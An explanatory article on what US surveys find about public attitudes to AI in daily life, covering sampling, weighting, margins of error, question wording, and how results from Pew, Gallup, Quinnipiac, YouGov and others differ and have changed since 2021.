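# Public opinion on AI in daily life: what surveys find and why their results differ

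## How is public opinion on AI measured?

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is what ordinary people believe and feel about AI, and what they do with it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the subject has come to include generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content on request. The best-known examples are chatbots, which people use by typing or talking to them. Researchers study public opinion on AI mostly through surveys, most of which cover Americans.

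Good surveys taken within a few months of each other can give very different numbers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys. In June 2026, 9% of respondents to a Pew Research Center survey were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. In March, 34% of Quinnipiac University's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives. Both pollsters drew random samples of US adults, but Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and Quinnipiac didn't. People can also expect AI to do more good than harm without feeling excited about it. In all five surveys, negative answers outnumbered positive ones, though by different margins.

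### Attitudes, toplines and bases

Survey researchers use "attitude" to cover belief, feeling and behaviour. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), stress that what people think does not determine how they feel, and that how they feel does not determine what they do. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes questions on all three: whether AI will do more harm than good, how excited or concerned people are, and which of eight things they have used AI tools for. In that poll, 51% had used AI to research a topic, while 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. An answer does not always fit into one category, though. Someone who answers "very concerned" may be anxious, or may just have concluded that AI will eliminate jobs.

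Pollsters publish a topline, which gives the overall percentages for each question before any breakdown by group. The topline can include results that a headline leaves out. In an example that Dreksler and colleagues take from Britain's Office for National Statistics, 43% of adults thought the risks and benefits of AI were equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. A headline based on only the last two figures could correctly say that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, but it would omit the most common answer.

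A survey percentage also depends on its base, the set of people who were asked the question. Ipsos (2026), polling for the research group Epoch AI, found that 80% of those asked had used an AI service to look up information or get recommendations. It asked only the 1,032 people who had used AI in the past week, about half of its sample of 2,021. The result therefore shows that at least about 40% of all adults had done so.

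### Weighting and the margin of error

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses, counting people from underrepresented groups as more than one person and people from overrepresented groups as less than one. Suppose adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but 10% of the sample. Each of them gets a weight of 2, and everyone older gets a weight of about 0.89. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for its June survey includes age, education, race, party and frequency of internet use among the characteristics used for weighting. Internet use matters particularly for AI polls because a sample with too many heavy internet users presumably also has too many chatbot users.

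The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, explains it as the range that would likely contain the answer if the pollster had talked to everyone. By convention "likely" means 95 times in 100. For a share $p$ in a simple random sample of $n$ people, the margin is

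$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Pollsters usually report the margin of error at $p = 0.5$, where it is widest. For a sample of 2,000 people, it is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/2000} = 0.0219$, or 2.2 percentage points.

Unequal weights widen the margin, because the result then leans harder on fewer people. The size of the penalty is called the design effect. With $w_i$ as the weight of person $i$, it is

$$\frac{n\sum w_i^2}{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}$$

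Dividing the sample size by this number gives the effective sample size, as Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, explains, and the effective size goes into the first formula in place of $n$. In the example with the under-30s the design effect is 1.11, so 2,000 people do the work of 1,800. Real AI polls vary a good deal. Ipsos had a design effect of just 1.02. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, in a survey of 1,320 adults in summer 2026, had 1.67. Here is what those penalties would do to a sample of exactly 2,000:

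| Design effect | Effective sample | Margin for one result | Margin for a change between two such polls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 (equal weights) | 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±3.1 points |
| 1.11 (under-30s example) | 1,800 | ±2.3 points | ±3.3 points |
| 1.67 (as at Annenberg) | 1,198 | ±2.8 points | ±4.0 points |

The last column is for judging trends. A three-point rise between two polls of 2,000 people each could be due to chance, even if all respondents are weighted equally.

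Subgroups have much wider margins of error than the whole sample. In AAPOR's example, a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of 3 points, but the figures for its 200 Hispanic respondents have a margin of 6.9. Ipsos printed no percentages for groups of fewer than 100, so its topline doesn't show how the 44 people with a Claude subscription pay for it. Enlarging an already large sample narrows the margin only slightly. An earlier Pew survey, from February 2026, had 5,119 respondents and a margin of 1.6 points (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*), while the June survey had 3,488 and a margin of 1.8.

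### Random samples and volunteers

This arithmetic assumes a probability sample, in which everybody has a known chance of selection. Pew runs a probability-based panel, which is a standing pool of respondents. It recruits them by mailing letters to a random sample of home addresses and asking for the adult with the next birthday, so nobody can volunteer. In an opt-in panel, people sign up themselves, often through online advertisements, in return for small rewards. Opt-in panels are far cheaper, and many published polls on AI use them.

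The best-known warning about opt-in panels comes from polling on another subject. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth." A month later, Pew asked its own panel the same question, with the same wording and format, and got 3%. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* attributes the difference to "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the money and tend to say yes. In an earlier experiment, Pew had asked an opt-in sample whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said they did, although the true share rounds to zero.

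Careless "yes" answers distort an estimate most when the true figure is small, and bogus respondents seem to claim to be young unusually often. An opt-in poll on how many young adults treat a chatbot as a companion would have both problems. A question about whether adults in general feel good or bad about AI is much less prone to these errors.

Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, argues against dismissing all opt-in polls. YouGov, which ran the Holocaust poll, has a good record, and opt-in polls did better than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, go further. They work for a survey firm that sells both kinds of sample, but their argument doesn't depend on that. They argue that random selection helps only if the people who answer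 resemble those who don't, and that very few answer. In Pew's June 2026 survey, for example, 12% responded to the recruitment survey, 74% of those whom Pew then invited joined the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 86% of the members sampled took the survey. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of 3%.

Weighting can't fully repair this. If the less educated people who answer are unusually interested in politics, giving them more weight makes the sample look more political than the country is. The same could happen with interest in technology. Pollsters can check election polls against the election result, but there is no official count of how worried people are about AI.

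Still, a probability panel prevents people from signing up under false identities, the problem that produced the Holocaust figure. It also makes the margin of error meaningful. AAPOR holds that the margin does not apply to opt-in polls, though many include one anyway. CBS News, for example, gave ±2.7 points for a May 2026 YouGov poll about AI, which surveyed 2,064 adults. Readers can treat such a figure as a rough guide to random error, but it does not cover the chance that the people who signed up don't represent the public.

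### Answers written by AI

AI agents are a new source of fake responses to opt-in surveys. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built one that answered surveys coherently and passed his attention checks and his tests for detecting AI. Researchers could spot older bots by their nonsensical answers, but they can no longer take a sensible answer as proof that a person gave it.

In a Pew Research Center *Q&A*, the center's head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, illustrates the incentive to cheat on surveys by imagining someone with five fake accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey. That person would earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and gets fewer than two surveys a month, at about $11 each, so cheating there would earn at most about $22 a month.

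How often AI agents answer online surveys is in dispute. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests caught agents while flagging few humans. The best one looked at typing rhythm, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. They then ran the survey on seven online platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each. The share of respondents who failed at least one of these five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, to 41% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Among the people who took the survey in person, it was 2.4%.

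Contamination can also bias the results of polls about AI in a particular direction. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. On the Mechanical Turk service, this made the whole sample look significantly more tolerant of AI than the verified humans. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the suspect answers.

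Other researchers find much less AI use in online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study in which under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked machine-written, compared with about 16% on Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot examine Prolific's detection tool. Part of the disagreement is over what to count. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), some of whom also have ties to Prolific, distinguish between a person who gets a chatbot's help with an answer and an agent that takes the survey alone. Getting help seems much more common. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI-assisted answers in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but no agents. The estimates differ several-fold, but Mechanical Turk has high rates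 in all of them, and the choice of platform seems to matter more than the survey being online.

### Wording, framing and the split ballot

Even with a perfect sample, a survey question can be misleading. A wording effect is a change in answers caused by the question's words or answer options, such as whether it offers a middle option. A framing effect comes from what people read or hear beforehand. If half the respondents read a paragraph about AI in cancer screening, the other half read one about layoffs, and everyone then answers the same question, any difference between the two halves' answers is a framing effect.

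The standard way to measure a wording effect is the split-ballot experiment. The pollster randomly divides one sample into groups, asks each a different version of the question in the same week, and compares the answers. Because the groups are random, a gap beyond the margin of error must come from the wording. Comparing two separate polls can't isolate the effect of wording in this way. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after giving a short definition. Pew now asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)" and treats the answers as one trend. Concern has grown a great deal in that series. The growth is very probably real, but there is no way to tell how much of the measured increase came from the new wording.

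Split ballots need large samples. With 1,000 respondents in each half, researchers can reliably detect only differences larger than about 4.4 percentage points. Uneven weights raise that threshold.

### From robots to tracking polls

Pollsters were asking about AI well before chatbots. The European Commission asked about it in its long-standing Eurobarometer surveys of the European Union in 2017, 2019 and 2020, covering robots and AI together in 2017. The landmark survey in the United States is the one Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's methods appendix, *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched them down to 2,000 by gender, age, race and education. The sample was therefore opt-in, with careful adjustment. The survey also included a split-ballot test of the words "AI" and "robots".

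Dreksler and colleagues draw on AI SHARE, a database led from Purdue University that is close to an inventory of survey questions about AI from 2014 to 2023. It holds 1,872 questions from 218 studies. Of the questions put to the general public, 88% concerned beliefs and knowledge, 7% behaviour and 4% feelings. So when ChatGPT arrived, researchers had asked relatively little about what people did with AI or how it made them feel. Most questions were about AI in general, and many were worded on the assumption that respondents knew what it was.

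The samples were also limited. Among the 112 studies with usable information, 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments. Most studied American adults as a whole, and Dreksler and colleagues call the Global South "starkly underrepresented". These patterns partly reflect how the database was built. It includes only questions in English, and 92% of its public surveys are academic, so it contains few commercial polls.

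Dreksler and colleagues also criticized the lack of long-term tracking in their review. Germany had a monthly tracker of a thousand people from 2020, and Britain had several government series, but as of January 2025 the reviewers knew of no long-running tracker in the United States. This slightly understates the work of Pew, which first asked its concerned-or-excited question in 2021.

The gap has since filled quickly, especially for questions about use. Ipsos (2026) asked Americans four times between March 2024 and April 2026 how often they use generative AI, in a series separate from its work for Epoch AI. The research institute NORC asked about everyday use in April, August and November 2025 (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage (October 2026)* (2026) continues the series that Ipsos runs for it. Quinnipiac repeated many of its April 2025 questions a year later.

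These trackers measure slightly different things. Epoch AI asks which services people used in the past week. NORC asks about "personal activities" and has a separate question about work. In its own tracker, Ipsos asks how often people "feel like" they use such tools, and skips anyone who is not at all familiar with the subject. All the trackers depend on people reporting their own behaviour correctly. Each can show whether use is rising, but a figure from one cannot be used to check a figure from another.

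## What do Americans think of AI in daily life, and how has that changed?

Far more Americans feel worried than excited about the spread of AI in daily life. The largest shift toward worry in Pew's records came within about eight months, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew has put the same basic question to its panel once a year since 2021: does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the results for every year:

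| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose by 15 points over the whole period, and 14 of those points came between the December 2022 survey and the next one. ChatGPT was only a few weeks old that December, so the timing fits the arrival of chatbots. But a yearly poll can't show whether people were reacting to the tools, to news about them or to something else. Over the whole period, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5.

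Concern has hardly changed since 2023. It rose two points between June 2025 and June 2026, but chance alone could produce a difference of up to 2.4 points between those two surveys. Concern held steady even though the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Excitement has fallen by half since 2021. Roser points out that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

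Pew's 2021 question defined the technology and referred to "computer programs", so its result isn't strictly comparable with later ones. The difference is smaller than it looks for at least some years, because people in Pew's 2023 and 2025 surveys read nearly the same definition one question earlier. The wording changed between 2021 and 2022, when concern rose by one point. The new wording may have hidden a change in that first year, for instance if concern was already growing but plain "AI" sounded less alarming than "computer programs". It can't explain the 14-point jump, because Pew used the new wording in the surveys before and after it.

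The results have been flat since 2023, but feelings may still have changed, because the question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is thoroughly alarmed now would give the same answer both times.

Americans are less pessimistic about AI's impact on themselves than about its impact on society. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. For the impact on themselves, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive.

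### When other polls date the change

Other pollsters also find that opinion has soured, but most put the change later, in 2025 or 2026. This is partly because their comparisons start too late to catch the jump in Pew's series. Gallup's begins in 2023, YouGov's in December 2024 and Quinnipiac's in April 2025. Their real disagreement with Pew is over what has happened since that jump.

Quinnipiac University asks Americans whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm and 38% more good. By March 2026, the split was 55% to 34%. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, so much of the change may have come from people making up their minds. Quinnipiac asked again in a poll released on September 30, 2026, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, and found a split of 53% to 34%. Those warnings seem to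 have had little effect on what people expected for their own daily lives.

Negative views of AI rose earlier and faster in YouGov's polls than in Pew's. YouGov found that in December 2024, 35% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be positive and 34% expected them to be negative. By March 2025 the split was 30% to 40%, and YouGov (2025) put the negative share at 47% in June. Pew's figure for concern did not change over that half year.

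Some of the change in YouGov's results was probably noise. In June, 26% expected positive effects. Two months later, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found 32%, from a sample of 1,122 people with a stated margin of 3.9 points. Two polls of that size can easily differ by five points when opinion hasn't changed. A March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026) and *The Economist* again found 47% on the negative side, but it used a new set of answers, including "equally positive and negative", so it doesn't extend the earlier series or show that opinion has levelled off.

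In Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved for two years, then slipped from 31% to 27%. From 2023 to 2025, then, Gallup found Americans warming to AI while Pew found no notable change. This may be because Gallup asks people to judge what AI does, while Pew asks how they feel about it. People can decide that AI has done less damage than they feared and still be uneasy about its future.

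The fourth series, from the medical research advocacy group Research!America, has an unclear start date. The polling firm Zogby Analytics offered people two statements, one saying that AI has tremendous potential to improve "my life" and the other that it poses significant risks to "my quality of life" through lost jobs, lost privacy or abuse of data. *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that support for the first statement fell from about 52% to 43%, while support for the second rose from about 33% to 49%, overtaking the first by 2026. One chart in the report dates the first survey to the third quarter of 2020, and another dates it to August 2023. If 2020 is right, the series spans the arrival of ChatGPT and is compatible with Pew's early jump. If 2023 is right, about half the public still saw mainly benefits just after that jump, and opinion worsened later. Research!America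 attributes the trend to people becoming better informed about AI. The polling doesn't establish that, and in Pew's series people heard much more about AI after 2023 without growing more concerned.

Together, the polls make it likely that opinion worsened twice, first in 2023 and again at some point between early 2025 and spring 2026. Almost all the evidence for the first shift comes from Pew, but Pew used large random samples and kept its wording the same. The second shift appears in Quinnipiac's and Gallup's random samples and in YouGov's opt-in polls. Only Pew's general question does not show it.

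More Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup, which asks about the next 10 years, found a rise from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in under a year. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21%.

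### Is AI moving too fast?

Polls disagree much less about the pace of AI. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. Seven months later, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, got nearly the same main result. In its survey of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026) and 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

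The polls differ in the less common answers. AP-NORC's three reported answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost nobody undecided, while one in six of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. When undecided people have to choose, most don't seem to choose "too fast", which makes the figure of just under two-thirds for that answer fairly reliable.

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 51% of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 38% said it was developing about as fast as they had expected. Some of the people who think AI is moving too fast must therefore have expected this pace.

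Most Americans who want to curb AI development would slow it rather than stop it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that offered four views of what American AI companies should do, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it.

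Quinnipiac's two answers add up to 77%, well above the 64% who told AP-NORC in the same month that AI was moving too fast. The mention of safety may explain some of that gap. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People can also want both caution and progress. About half of AP-NORC's respondents said promoting technological innovation should be a high priority for the government.

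### Which tasks would people give to AI?

General questions hide how much opinion varies from one use to another. In June 2025, Pew listed ten areas and asked how much of a role AI should play in each. Every item went to a random half of the sample, about 2,500 people, so differences of a few points between rows mean little. These are the results from Pew Research Center:

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role | Not sure |
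| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% | 14% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 35% | 35% | 13% | 16% |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 32% | 38% | 15% | 14% |
| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% | 16% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% | 17% |
| Providing mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% | 18% |
| Selecting who serves on a jury | 5% | 28% | 47% | 19% |
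| Deciding how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% | 13% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% | 15% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% | 16% |

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) describes people as accepting AI for heavy data analysis but wanting it kept out of personal matters. That description fits the top and bottom of the table but fits the middle less well, since jury selection and government aren't especially personal.

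The stakes don't explain the order either. Mistakes in developing a medicine or naming a suspect can ruin lives, yet most people still see a role for AI there. Another possible explanation is that people care whether a person or AI makes the decision. In the five most accepted areas, AI forecasts, searches, develops or identifies, and people can check the result before acting on it. In areas lower on the list, it selects, decides, judges and advises. Pew's list can't separate these explanations because it never pairs the same subject with both kinds of work. Separating them would take a split ballot that asks half the sample about AI choosing jurors and the other half about AI checking a list of jurors for conflicts of interest.

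Even where people accept AI, they usually want it to play a minor role. No more than 35% wanted it to play a big role in any area. People are similarly cautious about their own lives. In the same survey, 13% would let AI assist them a lot with day-to-day tasks, 60% a little and 27% not at all. So 73% would accept some help, while 50% were more concerned than excited, which means at least 23% of adults were in both groups.

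Pew also asked people to imagine liking something, or finding it helpful, and then learning that AI was behind it. If a local candidate had used AI to write a good speech, 71% would think less of the candidate. If AI had written a news article, 56% would be less confident about what they had learned from it. For a painting, 49% would like it less, and for a song, 38%. If AI had recommended a promising medical treatment, 45% would feel worse about what the doctor told them, but 13% would feel better, the largest positive share for any of the examples. People were guessing how they would react, and their real reactions could be milder or harsher. But the range is wide enough to show that people object far more to some uses of AI than to others, perhaps because they expect a speech to tell them something about the speaker but can enjoy a song without learning about its creator.

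This pattern was already present in 2023. In the survey that year in which concern jumped to 52%, Pew Research Center also asked whether AI was helping or hurting in eight areas. More people said it helped than hurt in five of them, including doctors' care of patients (37% to 20%) and finding products online (49% to 15%). On keeping personal information private, 10% said it helped and 53% said it hurt. More than a third had no view on any given item, which means many people were worried about AI in general before they had an opinion about particular uses.

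Newer polls word their questions about tasks differently, but opinion still varies widely from task to task. In March 2026, 64% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. They were split on health care, 45% to 43%. 51% opposed using AI to choose military targets, while 36% supported it, and 80% said they would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor.

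In that poll, Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 14% would rely on the human alone and 81% wanted both.

Doubts about what AI can do are easing. Gallup asked in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse or about as well. More people still answer "worse" than "better", but the share answering "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Pew found a similar change when it asked whether people would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share who said no fell from 63% to 54%, while the share who said yes stayed at 13% and more people said they were not sure. Americans have become a little less doubtful of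 AI's abilities but no less worried about it. Those who fear for jobs may find a more capable AI more worrying.

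## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Wording can shift a poll's result by 20 points or more, but mainly when it changes the answer options or what people have to judge. Replacing "AI" with another name usually matters less. In random samples of Americans from 2026, negative views always lead on general questions about AI, but the size of the lead depends on the question.

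### Five surveys, five questions

The five surveys Roser compared come from Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup (2026) with Bentley University, Quinnipiac University (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and Ipsos, whose results appear in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Quinnipiac's interviewers called random phone numbers, and the others used randomly recruited online panels. Quotation marks in the table show exact wording.

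| Survey (2026) | Question | Answers offered | Negative | Middle | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, June 22–28, 3,488 adults | Does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make people excited or concerned? | More excited; more concerned; equally both | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May 4–11, 3,270 adults | Does AI do more harm or more good? | More harm; more good; equal amounts | 39% | 52% | 9% |
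| Quinnipiac, March 19–23, 1,397 adults | "When it comes to your day-to-day life", will AI "do more good than harm or do more harm than good"? | The two in the question | 55% | None | 34% |
| Annenberg, June 16–July 19, 1,320 adults | "Over the next 10 years", what will be "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S."? | Very or somewhat positive; equal; somewhat or very negative; not sure | 39% | 35% | 18% |
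| Ipsos, October 9–13, 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | Degrees of good and bad, up to "extremely" | 57% | None | 42% |

Negative answers lead positive ones by margins ranging from 15 points in the Ipsos poll to 43 in Pew's. Roser concludes that wording matters but doesn't change which side is ahead.

Timing probably explains little of the range. Quinnipiac got almost the same split in September as in March. Annenberg asked the same question twice, and the negative share was 42% in February and March and 39% in the summer, a difference that chance could easily produce.

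Annenberg's two surveys also show how much individual answers vary when the wording stays the same. Most of the summer respondents had taken the earlier survey too. Among the 1,089 people who gave an opinion about AI's impact on the country both times, the correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers and 0 no relationship. So a fair number of people changed their answers within four months, while the overall results hardly changed.

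### When the subject changes

None of the five questions is about a particular use of AI, and positive answers can outnumber negative ones when a question is narrower or more personal. In the Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally and 49% called it bad for them. The same people answered both questions, so neither the sample nor the date can explain the difference. A Fox News poll of voters found a similar gap, with 50% saying AI was a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% saying it was good for society (Balara, 2025, *How do voters feel about AI?*).

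Quinnipiac's question is also about people's own lives, yet it produced a large negative lead, 53% to 34% in September 2026. The gap with the Ipsos result may partly reflect how many people expressed no opinion, about 13% on Quinnipiac's question and about 1% on Ipsos's. If all of Quinnipiac's undecided respondents had answered "more good", its split would have been 53% to 47%, close to the 49% to 50% that Ipsos found, but there is no direct evidence that undecided people lean that way. The gap may also exist because Quinnipiac asked for a prediction, while Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad.

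Annenberg asked the same question, with the same answer choices, about 13 areas in which AI might have an impact over the next 10 years. It covered seven of them in its first survey of 2026 and six in the summer. For medical research and discoveries, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one. Medical research was the only area where more respondents expected a positive impact than a negative one. In the other 12, negative answers led by margins ranging from 7 points for the effectiveness of government services to 63 for privacy.

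Mentioning a familiar product may help AI's image, though not reliably. In its *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), Napolitan News Service asked whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America. In December 2025, 41% said good and 40% said bad, a far better result for AI than most general questions produced. But in July 2025, "good" had led by 20 points on the same question. The drop to a 1-point lead is too large to be chance, and it fits Quinnipiac and Gallup findings that opinion worsened between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

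Answers can differ because two questions ask about different things, which isn't strictly a wording effect. For example, someone can consistently say that AI is good for them and bad for society. Headlines are misleading when they report both answers as what people think of "AI".

### What happens to people in the middle?

Three of the five surveys offered a middle option, and between 35% and 52% of respondents chose it. One way to compare these surveys with the other two is to leave the middle group out and look only at people who took a side. For Pew's concerned respondents and Quinnipiac's harm respondents, the shares are

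$$\frac{52}{52+9} = 85\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{55}{55+34} = 62\%$$

A gap of 23 points remains, and the calculation doesn't make the two questions equivalent.

The 85% is accurate for the people who took a side in Pew's survey, but it doesn't show what would happen if Pew removed the middle option. That depends on how the 37% in the middle would choose. The share of those answering who are concerned would be 91% if they all chose concern and 53% if they all chose excitement. To match Quinnipiac's 62%, 28 of the 37 points would have to go to excitement and 9 to concern. Leaving the middle group out assumes that its members would split 85 to 15, as everyone else did, which seems unlikely for people who have just said they are equally concerned and excited.

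A question about feelings also differs from a question about consequences, with or without a middle option. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that asked both, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, while 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. So at least 25% were concerned about AI without expecting it to do them more harm than good.

A middle answer can also reflect mixed feelings rather than indecision. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement in separate questions, so respondents could report both. Since 80% were concerned and 35% were at least somewhat excited, between 15% and 35% must have been both. For many of these people, "equally concerned and excited" may be the right answer. Pew's 9% is therefore not the share of Americans who feel any excitement about AI.

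Gallup's question is closer to Quinnipiac's, because both weigh harm against good. If the middle option were the only difference between them, the 52% who chose it in Gallup's survey would have to split into 16% for harm, 25% for good and 11% with no opinion to produce Quinnipiac's figures. That group would lean towards good, even though people who took a side in Gallup's survey chose harm by more than four to one.

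The rest of Roser's surveys fit this pattern. Among people who took a side, the negative share was 85% in Pew's survey, 81% in Gallup's and 68% in Annenberg's, all of which offered a middle option. It was lower in the two polls without one, at 62% in Quinnipiac's and 58% in Ipsos's. A middle option may therefore draw more people away from positive answers than from negative ones. These five polls can't prove that because they asked different questions, but a split ballot that offered the middle option to only some respondents, chosen at random, could.

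Sometimes two questions produce similar results once people who took neither side are excluded. The Washington Times (2026) describes an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, in which 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite. In addition, 46% had a negative view of AI and 26% a favourable one. Among those who took a side, 63% were negative on the first question and 64% on the second. But the same people were giving an overall judgement of AI both times, so these questions had much more in common than Pew's and Quinnipiac's do.

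### Is it the wording or the sample?

Two surveys from 2025 show how hard it can be to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the sample. When Ipsos asked Americans whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", 42% thought the benefits were greater and 41% thought the drawbacks were. In Pew's survey that year, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned.

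Pew asks how people feel about the "increased use" of AI and offers a middle answer. Ipsos asked for a judgement about products and services that use AI, which are easier to connect with practical benefits. It also worded the question as a favourable statement, and some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

Other random-sample surveys from 2025 suggest that the question explains much of the difference between the Ipsos and Pew results. Quinnipiac University's April 2025 poll offered no middle option, and 44% chose harm while 38% chose good, which is much closer to the Ipsos result than to Pew's. Gallup (2025) offered a middle option and found that 31% saw more harm and 57% saw equal amounts of each, which leaves at most 12% who saw more good. Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac all recruit at random, so opt-in recruitment can't explain why their results differ so much.

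The sample may matter too. In October 2025, the newsletter Second Raven repeated the Ipsos statement with 500 US adults, matched to the census, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*. It found that 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. Disagreement was half as common as in the Ipsos poll, and a near tie had become a 30-point lead for agreement. Chance alone can't explain so large a difference between samples of this size. Who took part may be the reason, but the two polls may also have presented the answers differently, since 30% took neither side in the second poll, compared with 17% in the first. Answers also depended on whether people had their own lives or society in mind. The Ipsos figures therefore aren't a solid baseline for measuring the effect of Pew's wording.

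Different kinds of samples can also give similar results when the questions are alike. In March 2026, YouGov asked its opt-in panel about AI's effects on society, and 47% expected negative effects, 16% positive effects and 27% an equal mix. Annenberg put its question about the country to a random panel at around the same time, and the corresponding figures were 42%, 17% and 32%. The type of panel changed these results by only about five points, unless the small differences in wording cancelled out a difference between the panels.

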